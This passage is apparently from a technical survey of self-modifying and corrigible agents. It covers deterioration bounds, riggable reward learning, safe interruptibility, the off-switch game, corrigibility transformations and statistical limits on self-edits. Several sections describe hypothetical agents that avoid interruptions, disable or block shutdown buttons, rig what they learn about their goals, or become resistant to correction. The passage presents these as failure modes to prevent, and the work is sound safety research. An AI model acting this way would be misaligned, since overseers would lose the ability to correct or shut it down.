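Tětek and colleagues show that an agent can come close to this limit. For example, each policy in a chain could install the next. The first 44 policies deliver parcels and earn 1 per step, and all later ones stand still and earn nothing. Discounted to the start, the loss from step 45 onward is 0.9⁴⁴ × 10, or about 0.097, so the agent can enter the chain without exceeding its permitted error of 0.1.

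Making the agent more accurate doesn't help much. If ε were ten times smaller, total failure would become possible only 22 steps later. For a more patient agent, with γ = 0.99 and the same one percent error, total failure becomes possible at step 460. But the limit grows exponentially for any discount factor below 1.

An agent that can't modify itself would decide again at step 45 using its old decision procedure. It would lose 10 by standing still, far more than its permitted error, so it would keep delivering. The self-modifying agent has replaced that procedure by then. This comparison assumes that the unmodified agent stays within ε of the best choice in every situation. If it were only within ε at the start, its fixed policy could also contain an instruction to stop at step 45. Self-modification is dangerous in this model because it can remove a decision procedure that would have rejected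 the mistake once it was close.

The limit is also only an average over what the agent may observe. Suppose a first percept has a probability of 0.01 and the agent installs a policy that fails completely after it. The failure loses up to 9 when it happens but lowers the expected value by at most 0.09, so an agent with ε = 0.1 may accept it. Even an agent with no error can install a policy that fails after a percept it gives zero probability. Tětek and colleagues therefore say that the theorem about realistic agents holds "almost surely" rather than in every case. Everitt and colleagues had excluded such percepts by assuming that the agent considers every percept possible.

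Whether the deterioration matters depends on why the agent discounts the future. If its designers really care about step 45 that little, they lose at most 0.1. But if they chose γ = 0.9 only because planning further ahead takes too much computation, they may lose something they value highly. The limit also describes the worst case, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that a typical agent would deteriorate this far. An agent whose mistakes are random may behave quite differently from one that makes the most harmful mistake available.

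### Why mistaken beliefs don't grow

Tětek and colleagues also consider agents that choose perfectly but have an inaccurate utility function or inaccurate beliefs. A misaligned agent has a utility function that is wrong by up to ε at each step. What they call an ignorant agent assigns any set of next percepts a probability that is wrong by up to ε. The table gives the most that each agent can lose.

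| Error | Largest loss | With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Utility function | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.2 out of 10 |
| Beliefs | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | about 1.65 out of 10 |

Neither formula contains t, so the limit is the same at step 1,000 as at step 1. The factor of 2 arises because the agent can undervalue the better action and also overvalue the worse one. If two actions are actually worth 1 and 0.98, an error of 0.01 in each can make both look worth 0.99, and the agent may choose the worse one every time.

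These losses don't grow, because the agent is still a perfect realistic agent by its own mistaken standard. It never installs a successor that is worse by that standard, so every successor pursues the same slightly wrong goal, or acts on the same slightly wrong beliefs, just as well as the first agent did.

An agent that is too impatient can suffer a large loss even if the loss doesn't grow. Suppose a robot can either earn 1 per step for seven steps and then nothing, or spend seven steps learning and then earn 1 per step forever. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, it values the first option at 5.2 and learning at 4.8, so it doesn't learn. If the correct discount factor is 0.99, the options are worth 6.8 and 93.2. The robot loses about 86 out of a possible 100 through a single choice, even if it never modifies itself.

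In a real agent, the two kinds of error will usually occur together, and any error in choosing, however small, allows exponential deterioration again. The model also makes mistakes about code look rarer than they are, because it assumes that the agent knows exactly how each available policy would behave. A real robot might misread a new planner's code and install it, believing it is safe. In this model, that would be an error in choosing, so it could grow, unlike an error in beliefs about the environment.

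### Predicting when the agent will change

Engineers can predict a hedonistic agent fairly well. It will change its goal as soon as it discovers how, to one it can satisfy without effort. They can't use the theory to predict when an ignorant agent will modify itself, because the agent is indifferent between modifying itself and leaving itself alone.

A perfect realistic agent never has a strict reason to modify itself in this model, because its policy already specifies the best response to every history. Any such reason must come from something the model leaves out, such as limited computing time or the way people and other agents respond to the code itself. A real robot may be unable to work out the best response with its present code, so a faster planner could improve its behaviour. A trading partner might refuse to hand over goods until the robot rewrites itself so that it is certain to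 pay. An engineer who wants to know when a realistic agent will change should therefore look for moments when new code would save computing time, or when somebody who can read the code makes an offer.

The model also leaves out the time a modification takes. If installing a policy took even one step of work, the agent would no longer be indifferent to changes that leave its behaviour equally good, because it would have a reason to avoid them.

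Everitt and colleagues deliberately allow the agent to make any modification at any time. If a perfect realistic agent makes only harmless changes when it has every option, it also makes only harmless changes when it has fewer options, provided that it can always keep its present policy. For an imperfect agent, having fewer options can reduce the harm from its changes. For example, a robot that can only switch among ten tested planners can't do worse than the worst sequence of those planners.

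Making changes rarer is less effective, because one change is enough. At step 1, the robot could install one policy that delivers parcels until step 44 and then stops. An outer loop that evaluated this policy only at step 1, using the robot's own discount factor, would accept it. If the loop repeated the evaluation at step 45 and restored the original policy when the loss exceeded 0.1, the robot could not keep standing still. But Tětek and colleagues warn that an agent with limited means of changing itself may achieve almost any change over a long time, for example by exploiting bugs or influencing its operators.

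They also ask whether an agent that knew the size of its own errors would be more reluctant to modify itself. In their model, this knowledge wouldn't necessarily help, because the agent would have to think about its errors with the same procedure that makes them.

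## Agents that can influence what they learn about their goals

An agent that knows its utility function has reason to protect it. But designers often can't write down exactly what they want, so they may instead let the agent learn its reward function from people while it works. The agent then has to choose when and whom to ask about its goal. If different choices lead to different goals, an agent that maximizes reward will try to end up with one that is easy to achieve.

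*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and accepts the first answer as final. She can expect a reward of 10 if the answer is "banker" but only 1 if it is "doctor", because that goal is harder to achieve. If she already knows that her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor", she asks her mother, and so chooses her goal without learning anything.

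### Riggable and influenceable learning

A process for learning rewards gives each candidate reward function R a probability P(R | h) after every complete history h of actions and observations. The process is uninfluenceable if facts about the environment determine the goal and the history only helps the agent find out those facts. Formally, there must be a fixed rule η that gives the probability of R in each possible environment μ, such that

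P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h)

The agent's actions can affect how much it finds out about μ, but they have no effect on η.

A process is unriggable if no policy changes the reward function that the agent learns on average. Let e(h) be the average of the candidate reward functions after history h, weighted by their probabilities. Then, from any point hₘ in the agent's life, the sum

Σₕ P(h | hₘ, π) e(h)

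must be the same for every policy π. Whether the child's questions meet these conditions depends on what she believes about her parents:

| The child's beliefs | Influenceable | Riggable |
|---|---|---|
| Her parents agree, and either career is equally likely | No | No |
| Each parent independently says either career with equal probability | Yes | No |
| Her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor" | Yes | Yes |

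Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because an agent can't expect its beliefs about a fixed fact to move in a particular direction. The second row shows that an unriggable process can still be influenceable. Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, so the child can't make either answer more likely by choosing whom to ask. But if her parents disagree, her choice still determines her career.

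An agent can exploit an unriggable learning process. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as White or Black, and the agent receives a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two rewards without swapping the sides. Whether or not it swaps them, it is equally likely to be rewarded for a White win or a Black win, so the process is unriggable. But after the swap, the agent is rewarded when its own side loses, and losing is much easier than winning.

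Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, then for any unriggable process one can construct an uninfluenceable process that leads to the same optimal behaviour. But the construction may need new reward functions. For the second row, the constructed process gives the child the goal 1.5 × banker − 0.5 × doctor if both parents would say "banker", and an equal mixture if they would disagree. When she hears "banker" from one parent, these two cases are equally likely, and their average is the ordinary banker goal. She behaves as before, but neither parent wanted her to have a goal that counts success as a doctor against her. Showing that a process is unriggable therefore doesn't show that the agent learns what people meant.

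### A choice that is worse under every goal

Now suppose the mother will say "banker", the father will say "doctor", and asking the mother carries a penalty of 1 whatever the child's goal turns out to be.

| | Reward under the banker goal | Reward under the doctor goal | Goal she learns | Reward she counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | Banker | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | Doctor | 1 |

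Asking the father is better under both goals, but the child asks her mother because she compares 9 under one goal with 1 under the other. The hedonistic agent, which judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that step, makes a similar comparison.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never makes a choice that is certain to be worse under every candidate goal. They also prove that a process is riggable if and only if one can relabel its reward functions so that the best policy makes such a choice. Relabelling changes what each goal rewards but not the learning process. An agent with a riggable process therefore might not make such a choice under the rewards its designers specified. Without the extra cost, for example, asking either parent is equally good under each goal.

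### Choosing when to ask, and when to stop

An agent can influence what it learns by choosing when to ask, just as it can by choosing which parent to ask. Suppose a delivery robot's manager prefers speed in the morning but careful handling after the day's complaints arrive at noon. If speed is easier to achieve and the first answer is final, a robot that knows the manager's habits will ask before noon.

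A robot can also influence which goal it learns by asking the same question repeatedly. Suppose the manager picks the easy or hard goal at random each time, and the latest answer counts. A robot that asks once gets the easy goal half the time. If it asks again after hearing the hard goal, its chance of getting the easy goal rises to 75 percent, and with up to ten questions it exceeds 99.9 percent. The robot can't influence any single answer, but the process is still riggable because the robot decides when to stop asking.

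If the manager has a settled preference, the robot can't raise its average confidence in the easy goal by stopping early. Suppose the two possible preferences are equally likely and the manager reports the right one 80 percent of the time. The robot stops if the first answer is the easy goal and otherwise asks once more. It ends up 80 percent sure of the easy goal with probability 0.5, 50 percent sure with probability 0.16, and about 6 percent sure with probability 0.34. Its average confidence is still 50 percent. The robot can therefore decide when to ask by weighing the value of the information against the effort of getting it.

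Armstrong and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on a version of the career example in a small grid. Money lies one step north of the starting square, a stethoscope one step south, the father one step west, and the mother two steps east. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, and an agent that asks nobody gives each goal a probability of one half. They treated the mother's answer as correct, and compared the standard agent with a "counterfactual" agent whose goal is whatever the mother would say if asked.

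| Parents' answers | What the standard agent does | Reward it counts | Its reward by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer random | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

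In the first row, the standard agent has learned what the mother will say but still makes the trip to ask her, because only hearing the answer changes its goal. In the second, it avoids asking because an easy goal currently has half the weight, and the answer would leave it with only a hard one. In the third, it asks the father because he is closer. This counts as a loss only because the mother is treated as right, but the useless trip and the refusal to ask are faults whichever parent is right.

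### Tying the goal to a fact

The remedy is to define the goal by something that the agent's actions can't change. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a reward written in an envelope. If the agent must maximize the reward that somebody wrote there an hour ago, it can learn the goal but can't change it. If the goal is whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write an easy goal itself. The designers could instead specify the reward that someone would have written if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent could still put its own note in the envelope, but it would learn nothing from that note about what the person would have written.

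Designers can apply this method to any learning process by choosing a default policy. The agent's goal is then whatever it would have learned by following that policy. In the grid, the default was to go straight to the mother. The agent doesn't have to follow the default if it can work out the answer another way, which is why it walked directly to the money in the first case.

This requires the designers to choose the default beforehand and to define terms such as "asking" and "parent" precisely enough for a machine. The agent also needs a way to estimate what would have happened, and the default has to lead to a good answer. It would not if a manager could discover only from the robot's first week at work that quiet matters more than speed, because without the robot the manager would never have written that down.

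The method also conflicts with letting people correct the learning process later. Armstrong and colleagues expect that a learning process people can modify while the agent runs will almost certainly be riggable. The method is therefore easiest to use when the relevant preference already exists and leaves evidence that the agent can't forge. If preferences change over time, designers also have to decide which moment's preferences count.

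Another way to remove the incentive to rig is to add a correction to the learned reward so that its average is the same under every policy. But the correction can give some goals negative weight, as in the career example, and the agent then has a reason to do badly at something people may want.

Many models of learning from people assume that the agent cannot change the objective it is learning, which makes rigging impossible. In the assistance games that *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) studies, for example, a human knows the objective from the start and the robot has to infer it from the human's actions. Assuming a fixed objective is reasonable when the human is a customer who has already chosen a delivery address, but less so when the human is a manager who forms opinions while watching the robot work.

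### Interruptions that distort learning

People also correct agents by interrupting them. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for bringing in a box from outside. Half the time it rains, and someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. This lowers the average reward for a trip outside to 0.5, which gives the robot an incentive to stay indoors even though its operators consider the boxes outside more important.

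Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to build the interruption into the agent as a temporary change of policy. When the operator presses a button, the robot may follow an override policy, such as driving back indoors. Its behaviour is then a mixture of its own policy π and the override:

θI × override + (1 − θI) × π

Here, I is the probability that the present situation calls for an interruption, and θ limits how often the override takes effect. θ must start below 1, because constant interruptions could stop the agent from exploring, but it must approach 1 over time. One allowed schedule is θ = 1 − 1/ln t. After a million steps, a press would still fail about 7 percent of the time, though the operator could keep pressing.

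An agent is safely interruptible if, for every rule about when to interrupt and every override policy, some such schedule gives

V*(t) − V^π(t) → 0

V* is the value of acting optimally from now on, and V^π is the value of following the agent's own policy. Both are calculated from the history the interruptions produced and assume no further interruptions. The agent may therefore behave differently while the override is active, but in the long run the interruptions must not distort what it does on its own.

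An example from one of their proofs shows how an agent can fail this test. Suppose a robot can stay in the depot and earn 0.9 per step, or use a route through the lobby and earn 1 per step. In the lobby, a guard may override it for one step, during which it earns nothing. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, the lobby route is worth 2 without interruptions, and staying in the depot is worth 1.8. If the override works at least half the time, the lobby route is worth less than 1.75. A robot that accounts for interruptions therefore stays in the depot, where the guard never overrides it.

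### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

Sarsa corrects its stored estimates after every step, as Q-learning does, but towards a different target. If action a in situation s earns r and leads to situation s′, the targets for the estimate Q(s, a) are:

Q-learning: r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next

Suppose the robot's estimates are already correct for a world without interruptions. In the lobby, continuing is worth 2 and the action the guard imposes is worth 1. The robot drives into the lobby and the guard overrides it. Q-learning's target for that drive is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, because the best action in the lobby is still worth 2. Sarsa's target is 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, which is below the 1.9 the robot expects from waiting one step in the depot. If the guard overrides it often enough, a robot using Sarsa learns to avoid the lobby.

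Orseau and Armstrong repair Sarsa by drawing the next action a′ in its update from the agent's own policy, even if the override chose the actual move. The modified algorithm, Safe-Sarsa, learns the same values as Sarsa would without interruptions.

The proofs for Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa assume a finite environment in which the agent can get from any situation to any other and tries every action infinitely often. For an idealized agent that no computer could run, Orseau and Armstrong prove a weaker version of the result, which holds on average over time. They leave open whether methods that search directly for a good policy can easily be made safe. They note that interruptions on a known schedule, such as every night at 2:00, may need a completely different solution, because the agent should then prepare for them.

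### Ignoring interruptions and having no reason to avoid them

Safe interruptibility concerns what an agent learns from interruptions, and an agent can meet the definition without having any reason to keep its interruption button working. For example, a safely interruptible robot may drive over the button's cable and damage it if the cable lies across the quickest route.

The protection also depends on how people interrupt the agent. If the guard picks up a Q-learning robot and carries it to the depot, the robot records this as an ordinary result of entering the lobby, so its estimate for the lobby falls, as in the warehouse.

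An agent that plans ahead may avoid interruptions it has never experienced. In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) points out that Orseau and Armstrong's approach needs a description of the world that leaves out the agent and the shutdown signals. A robot whose model includes the button can calculate that it would get more reward if the button didn't work. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) separates the requirement to shut down on request from the requirement not to try to prevent the request. A robot could obey every request it receives and still keep its operator from making one.

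Conversely, an agent may have no reason to avoid interruptions because it learns from them. In the off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, a robot shares a human's goals but is unsure what they are. Suppose it considers an action equally likely to be worth 10 or −10, and switching off is worth 0. Acting immediately is worth 0 on average. If the robot first lets a human who knows the action's value switch it off when the action is harmful, the average rises to 5.

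*The Veto Variable* (2026) emphasizes that the result depends on the human's judgement and the robot's uncertainty. If the human makes the wrong decision 20 percent of the time, waiting is worth 3. If the robot is also 95 percent sure that the action is good, waiting is worth 7.5 and acting is worth 9, so the robot has a reason to disable the switch. People most need the switch when that confidence is mistaken. The game also assumes that the robot already wants what the human wants, which designers don't know how to guarantee.

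### Goals that accept correction

Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Hudson proposes a way to turn almost any goal into one that accepts updates, without requiring the agent to be uncertain. In his example, an agent must cross a tile on the way to its target, and it may receive a shutdown request there. It can take a detour to press a button that blocks such requests. If the designers penalize refusing a request, the agent takes the detour. If they reward accepting one, it goes back to the tile to trigger more requests.

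Hudson first lets the agent refuse updates at no cost, which makes detours pointless. The new goal then rewards each action as if the agent had refused, with a small bonus δ for accepting:

New reward = Q(action while refusing updates) + δ if the agent accepts

Q is the action's long-term value under the original goal. The agent receives this reward when it selects the action and ignores all later rewards. Suppose the target is worth 8, the detour lowers that value to 7, a shutdown request arrives half the time, and δ is 0.1.

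| Action | Original goal | New goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly, refuse updates | 8 | 8 |
| Go directly, accept updates | 4 | 8.1 |
| Take the detour, refuse updates | 7 | 7 |
| Take the detour, accept updates | 7 | 7.1 |

The agent goes directly to the target and accepts a shutdown on the way. It also gains nothing by steering people towards an easier goal, since the calculation assumes that it refuses whatever they request. *MONA* (2025) makes a related point with causal diagrams. An agent has an incentive to control something if its action affects that thing and that thing affects its reward. An agent that optimizes only its current step therefore has no incentive to control later rewards.

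Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible and does not reduce performance before an update request arrives, provided that an action's effects don't depend on the agent's goal. The agent still needs good estimates of Q, and blocking updates must leave it worse off. If the button that blocks updates lay on the agent's direct route, pressing it could be just as good as leaving it alone. In a fruit-picking experiment on a grid, supervisors updated the agent's goal when they saw it pick unripe fruit. Agents with a large reward for updates often ignored ripe fruit beside them to get updated, while agents with the transformed goal came closest to the intended behaviour.

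Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves that no single reward function can make an agent fully corrigible in every environment where it can shut down, rewrite its rewards or earn reward from harmful states. The proof concerns agents that value future rewards, so it doesn't contradict Hudson's result. Nayebi's design combines five utilities, weighted to put safety before the task. The highest-ranked utility rewards waiting for human approval. In a single round, the agent's best policy is always to wait, so it no longer chooses when to ask, but a person has to answer every time.

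The guarantee is much weaker over several rounds. Nayebi's conditions on the weights can hold only if the discount factor is below 1/11, so a reward in the next round must count for less than an eleventh of a reward now. The upper bound on the probability of failure also multiplies the agent's errors by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of rounds, as in the results of Tětek and colleagues. With a discount factor of 0.05, part of this factor is 168,421 for five rounds and about 539 billion for ten.

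## Statistical limits on repeated self-modification

Statistical learning theory can bound how badly an agent's later versions will perform, even when it doesn't predict any individual change. The bounds depend on which rules the agent could end up using and how much data it has, but usually not on why the agent changes itself.

A learner generalizes if it does about as well on new cases as on the cases it learned from. Suppose a robot has to predict when a corridor will be crowded, using a log of 20 observations and rules of the form "crowded from time k onward". If one of these rules fits all 20 observations, it will probably work tomorrow too, because a rule this simple rarely fits by accident. Now suppose the robot edits itself so that a rule can list up to ten separate crowded periods. It can then fit any log of 20 observations perfectly, even one filled in by coin tosses, so a perfect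 fit is no longer a reason to trust the rule.

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures this difference in capacity. It is the largest number of cases that a family of rules can label in every possible way. The robot's first family has a VC dimension of 1, because its rules can label any one time crowded or quiet but can't label an earlier time crowded and a later one quiet. A family that allows one crowded period has a VC dimension of 2, and a family that allows ten has a VC dimension of 20.

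Let K be the VC dimension of a family, and let n be the number of cases, all drawn independently from the same source. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, every rule in the family satisfies

|true error − measured error| ≤ c √((K + ln(1/δ))/n)

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on the family. If c were 1, then with 10,000 cases and δ = 0.05 the two errors would differ by at most 0.036 for K = 10 and 0.32 for K = 1,000. The bound covers all the rules at once, so an engineer can use it without knowing which rule the robot will choose.

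### What each kind of edit does

Wang and colleagues apply this bound to agents that can edit the five parts of a learner.

| Part | Example | Effect on the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Family of rules | The robot allows itself another crowded period | Changes capacity directly |
| Layout | It adds a layer to a neural network | Changes capacity if the new layout can represent different rules |
| Update rule | It makes larger corrections | Leaves capacity as it is, so it can't repair a family that is too rich |
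| Computing substrate | It moves to another computer | None if each computer can simulate the other |
| Scheduler | It reviews proposals weekly instead of daily | Matters only through the edits it lets through |

Moving to a computer with a small, fixed memory can make learning impossible even when capacity is low. Suppose the robot has to learn a threshold that could be any whole number. If its memory has only N possible states, some logs that require different thresholds will leave it in the same state, so it will get the threshold wrong for at least one of them.

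The last row means that an agent that chooses when to change can have the same guarantee as one on a fixed schedule, if it always picks the best-fitting rule in its current family. Wang and colleagues prove a different bound for agents that learn in small steps and may stop before finding that rule. This bound grows with the total size of the steps, and it requires a schedule that would stay the same if one training example were replaced. A robot that trains longer because its latest deliveries went badly does not meet this requirement.

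### The boundary theorem

Let 𝒢 be the union of all families of rules that the agent's decision procedure could lead it to adopt. The main theorem is that a distribution-free guarantee survives self-modification if and only if 𝒢 has a finite VC dimension. "Distribution-free" means that one can specify in advance how much data is enough for a required accuracy, whatever the data's source.

If the VC dimension of 𝒢 is finite, the proof goes as follows:

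1. With enough data, the measured error of every rule in 𝒢 is probably within ε of its true error.
2. The agent's final family is part of 𝒢, whichever edits led to it.
3. The agent picks the rule in that family with the lowest measured error.
4. It may underestimate that rule's error by ε and overestimate the best rule's error by ε, so its choice is at most 2ε worse than the best.

If the VC dimension is infinite, no amount of data is always enough. The standard argument is:

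1. For any number m of training cases, there are 2m possible cases that the reachable rules can label in every way.
2. Suppose that all 2m cases are equally likely and that coin tosses decided their labels.
3. The agent sees at most m of them, and it can only guess the labels of the others.
4. Its average error is therefore at least 1/4, although some reachable rule makes no errors at all.

Limiting the VC dimension of each family separately isn't enough. If every family the robot adopts contains a single rule, its VC dimension is always 0, but 𝒢 still has an infinite VC dimension if edits can take the robot to any rule. The first version of the paper, *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, stated the condition for each family separately, while the current version, *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, states it for all of them together.

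The guarantee is limited because it compares the agent's final rule only with others in its final family, so an agent that has edited itself into a family of bad rules can still satisfy it. The negative half of the theorem is also limited, since it concerns the worst possible source of data. A robot that adds a crowded period only when its log has grown enough to support one can eventually learn any pattern with finitely many periods, though nobody can say beforehand how long that will take.

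### Edits that raise the score and weaken learning

An agent may have a reason to cross this boundary. Wang and colleagues consider an agent whose utility rewards a good fit to its present data and adds a bonus for capacity. The agent makes an edit whenever it can prove that the edit would immediately raise its utility. If some available edit always adds capacity without worsening the fit, the bonus leads the agent to keep making such edits, and its capacity eventually exceeds any limit.

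This proof depends heavily on the bonus and on the word "immediately". Schmidhuber's Gödel machine counts expected reward over the rest of its life, so it could reject an edit that would make its later predictions worse. Without the bonus, an agent that already fits its data perfectly gains nothing from more capacity. But by then it may already have too much capacity for its data, like the robot with ten crowded periods and 20 observations.

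Wang and colleagues propose an acceptance rule, called Two-Gate, that prevents this. An edit must pass two checks:

- On a separate set of validation cases, it lowers the measured error by at least 2ε + τ.
- The new family lies inside a fixed set of rules whose VC dimension is at most K.

Here ε is the largest likely difference between measured and true error for rules in the fixed set, and τ is the improvement the engineers require. The first check counts ε twice because the test may underestimate the new rule's error and overestimate the old rule's. With high probability, every accepted edit lowers the true error by at least τ. If the robot starts with an error of 0.30, the best rule in the set has an error of 0.10, and τ is 0.02, the robot can make at most ten accepted edits. An engineer knows this limit in advance without knowing what the edits will be or when the robot will make them.

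The robot can use the same validation cases for every edit, because ε covers all the rules in the set at once. The engineers must choose the set and both thresholds before they look at those cases. The checks are also demanding, because with the earlier figure of 0.036 for ε, an edit has to lower the measured error by more than nine percentage points.

The engineers can raise the cap as data accumulate. In the paper's first version, the suggested cap is proportional to the square root of the number of training cases, so four times as much data allows twice the capacity. In practice, engineers would have to estimate capacity from something they can count, such as a network's parameters. According to the current version, an estimate that is correct for each network separately may still be too low for all the permitted networks together.

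The first version also reports simulations. In one, an agent without a cap kept enlarging its family of rules and finished with a test loss of 0.409, while an agent that used Two-Gate accepted a few early edits and finished at 0.350. In another, the family stayed fixed, and an agent that kept updating had a larger gap between test and training loss than one that stopped at a preset limit. These results agree with the theory, but they come from small constructed tasks, and the current version omits them.

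### The cost of testing many edits

If engineers test each edit on new cases, they don't need to limit the agent's capacity, because the agent can't have fitted its rule to cases it has never seen. But a useless edit can still pass by luck. If each test has a 5 percent error rate, about 50 of 1,000 useless edits could pass.

Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of cases needed to avoid this. Suppose the old and new versions of an agent attempt the same tasks, and the difference between their scores on each task lies between −1 and 1. If the new version is no better on average, the probability that it nevertheless appears better by at least 0.02 over n tasks is at most

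exp(−n × 0.02²/2)

For one edit and a 5 percent chance of error, n, the number of test cases per edit, has to be about 15,000. To keep the total chance of error at 5 percent over 1,000 edits, each test may have only a 0.005 percent chance of error, and n rises to about 49,500. This is only 3.3 times as many cases per edit, because n grows with the logarithm of the number of edits. If every test uses new cases, the 1,000 edits need 49.5 million in total.

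These numbers limit the risk of accepting useless edits, but they don't ensure that good edits pass the test. An edit with a true gain of exactly 0.02 will have a measured gain below 0.02 about half the time, and the test will then reject it.

An agent that decides when to change itself may not know how many edits it will propose. It can give each test a shrinking share of the total error δ, such as δ/(k(k + 1)) for test number k. The shares never add up to more than δ, however many tests there are. With δ = 0.05, the first test gets 0.025 and the tenth gets about 0.00045. The thousandth test would need about 84,000 cases, compared with 49,500 if the engineers had planned for exactly 1,000 edits.

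### The Statistical Gödel Machine

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *SGM*, use such an error budget to replace the proof that a Gödel machine requires. Their Statistical Gödel Machine works as follows:

1. A proposer suggests an edit, using any method.
2. A short screening test discards edits that don't look promising.
3. The system assigns the next share of the error budget to a confirmation test, which compares the current version with the edited one on newly drawn cases.
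4. If the edit passes, the system installs it and later proposals start from the new version. Otherwise the old version stays.

The confirmation test uses up its share of the budget whether or not the edit passes. With probability at least 1 − δ, every edit the system installs is an improvement. The success-story algorithm has no such protection against changes that look good by chance.

One form of the test treats each comparison as a bet. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and stakes a fixed fraction of her money, perhaps 20 percent, on the new version each time. If the new version is no better, her money doesn't grow on average, and the probability that she ever reaches $20 is at most 5 percent. The system accepts the edit if she reaches $20, which she would do after 17 straight wins.

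This limit holds at every moment of the test, so the agent can check the result at any time and stop as soon as the edit passes. This removes one danger of letting an agent time its own evaluations, that it may stop at a lucky moment. The limit gives no protection if the agent can also choose which cases the test contains.

Wu and colleagues tested the system on programs that approximate integrals, where an edit changes how finely the program divides the area under a curve. When edits were accepted on screening alone, 76.5 percent of 2,000 simulated runs accepted at least one harmful edit. With the error budget, no runs did, but the tests used 8.9 times as many comparisons. In another simulation, the edits had known effects and the useful ones gave only small gains. The table compares the shared budget with a simpler rule that tests each edit separately at 5 percent.

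| | Separate 5 percent tests | Shared 5 percent budget |
|---|---|---|
| Integrals: runs that accepted a bad edit | 0 | 0 |
| Integrals: problems solved at the end | 77.68% | 77.66% |
| Integrals: comparisons per run | 2,634 | 2,848 |
| Small gains: runs that accepted a useless or harmful edit | 3.95% | 0.15% |
| Small gains: useful edits accepted per run | 1.30 | 0.32 |

In the second simulation, the shared budget rejected about three quarters of the useful edits that the simpler rule accepted. It prevented almost no harm, because nearly all the mistakes it avoided were edits with no effect. Part of the loss came from the betting test, which is poor at detecting small gains when each bet stakes 20 percent. But the budget would be restrictive with any test. For a gain of 0.10, the tenth confirmation detected the improvement less than 5 percent of the time, and the best possible test with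 the same 512 observations would have detected it less than 15 percent of the time.

The system also ran on an image classifier. In the first round, a lower learning rate raised accuracy by 11.9 percentage points on 25,000 confirmation draws, so the system installed the new version. The second candidate looked 0.4 points better during development but was slightly worse in confirmation, so the system kept the version it had. This confirms that the procedure can run on a real network, but two decisions are too few to estimate how often it makes mistakes.

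The 2025 version claimed more, including a certified gain of 5.5 points on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small labelled images. The revised version treats that experiment as exploratory. The 5.5 points came from a comparison with a different baseline, and the matched runs give a gain of 1.5 points.

Wu and colleagues also prove that an agent with such a budget will eventually stop changing if the shares add up to a finite total and no single test can provide more than a fixed amount of evidence. As the shares shrink, the required evidence grows until the tests can rarely supply it. The expected number of accepted edits is therefore finite, even if useful edits never run out. For tests with 512 win-or-lose observations, the proof gives an upper bound of 2⁵¹² × δ on this number, which is too large to help an engineer predict when the changes will end. The agent could continue if its tests grew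 longer. It could also start again with a new budget, but this would give up the original lifetime guarantee.

### Whether corrections stop working

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) applies the capacity argument to safety. People correct an agent with a limited number of examples. If the agent's capacity grows far beyond what those examples can determine, it may treat each correction as an isolated exception. Suppose people tell a robot on 20 occasions not to drive past sleeping patients. A robot with enough capacity could memorize those 20 times and places and keep doing it everywhere else. It would still pass any test that repeated the original cases.

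Most discussions of corrigibility concern agents that have a reason to resist correction, but here an agent could become hard to correct without one. Wang and colleagues also suggest that an agent might deliberately make itself harder to teach if corrections tend to lower its utility.

This argument is unproven, because the boundary theorem shows only that some source of data will defeat an agent with unlimited capacity, not that people's corrections are such a source. The paper includes a small study, described as a toy, in which one learner stopped training at a set limit and another continued well past it. Their accuracy on familiar data was almost the same, at 0.917 and 0.915, but the gap between test and training loss was 0.030 for the first learner and 0.058 for the second. Both then received the same corrections, which raised accuracy on unseen cases by 0.0050 for the first and 0.0044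 for the second. This difference is small compared with the reported spreads of 0.0039 and 0.0033. The study kept the family of models fixed, so it tested longer training rather than growing capacity.

The paper also proposes a practical test that doesn't depend on the theory. Before accepting an edit, engineers could give the edited agent a fixed set of corrections and measure how much its behaviour also improves in cases the corrections didn't cover. They would reject any edit that reduced this improvement below a set minimum.

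### Large networks that generalize anyway

Large neural networks are a counterexample to warnings about capacity. Wu and colleagues' classifier has roughly 11 million parameters and was trained on about 50,000 images. A bound based on its VC dimension would be too loose to be useful, but the network correctly classified 77 percent of unseen images into 100 categories. Training seems to favour rules that generalize, even when the network could represent many that don't.

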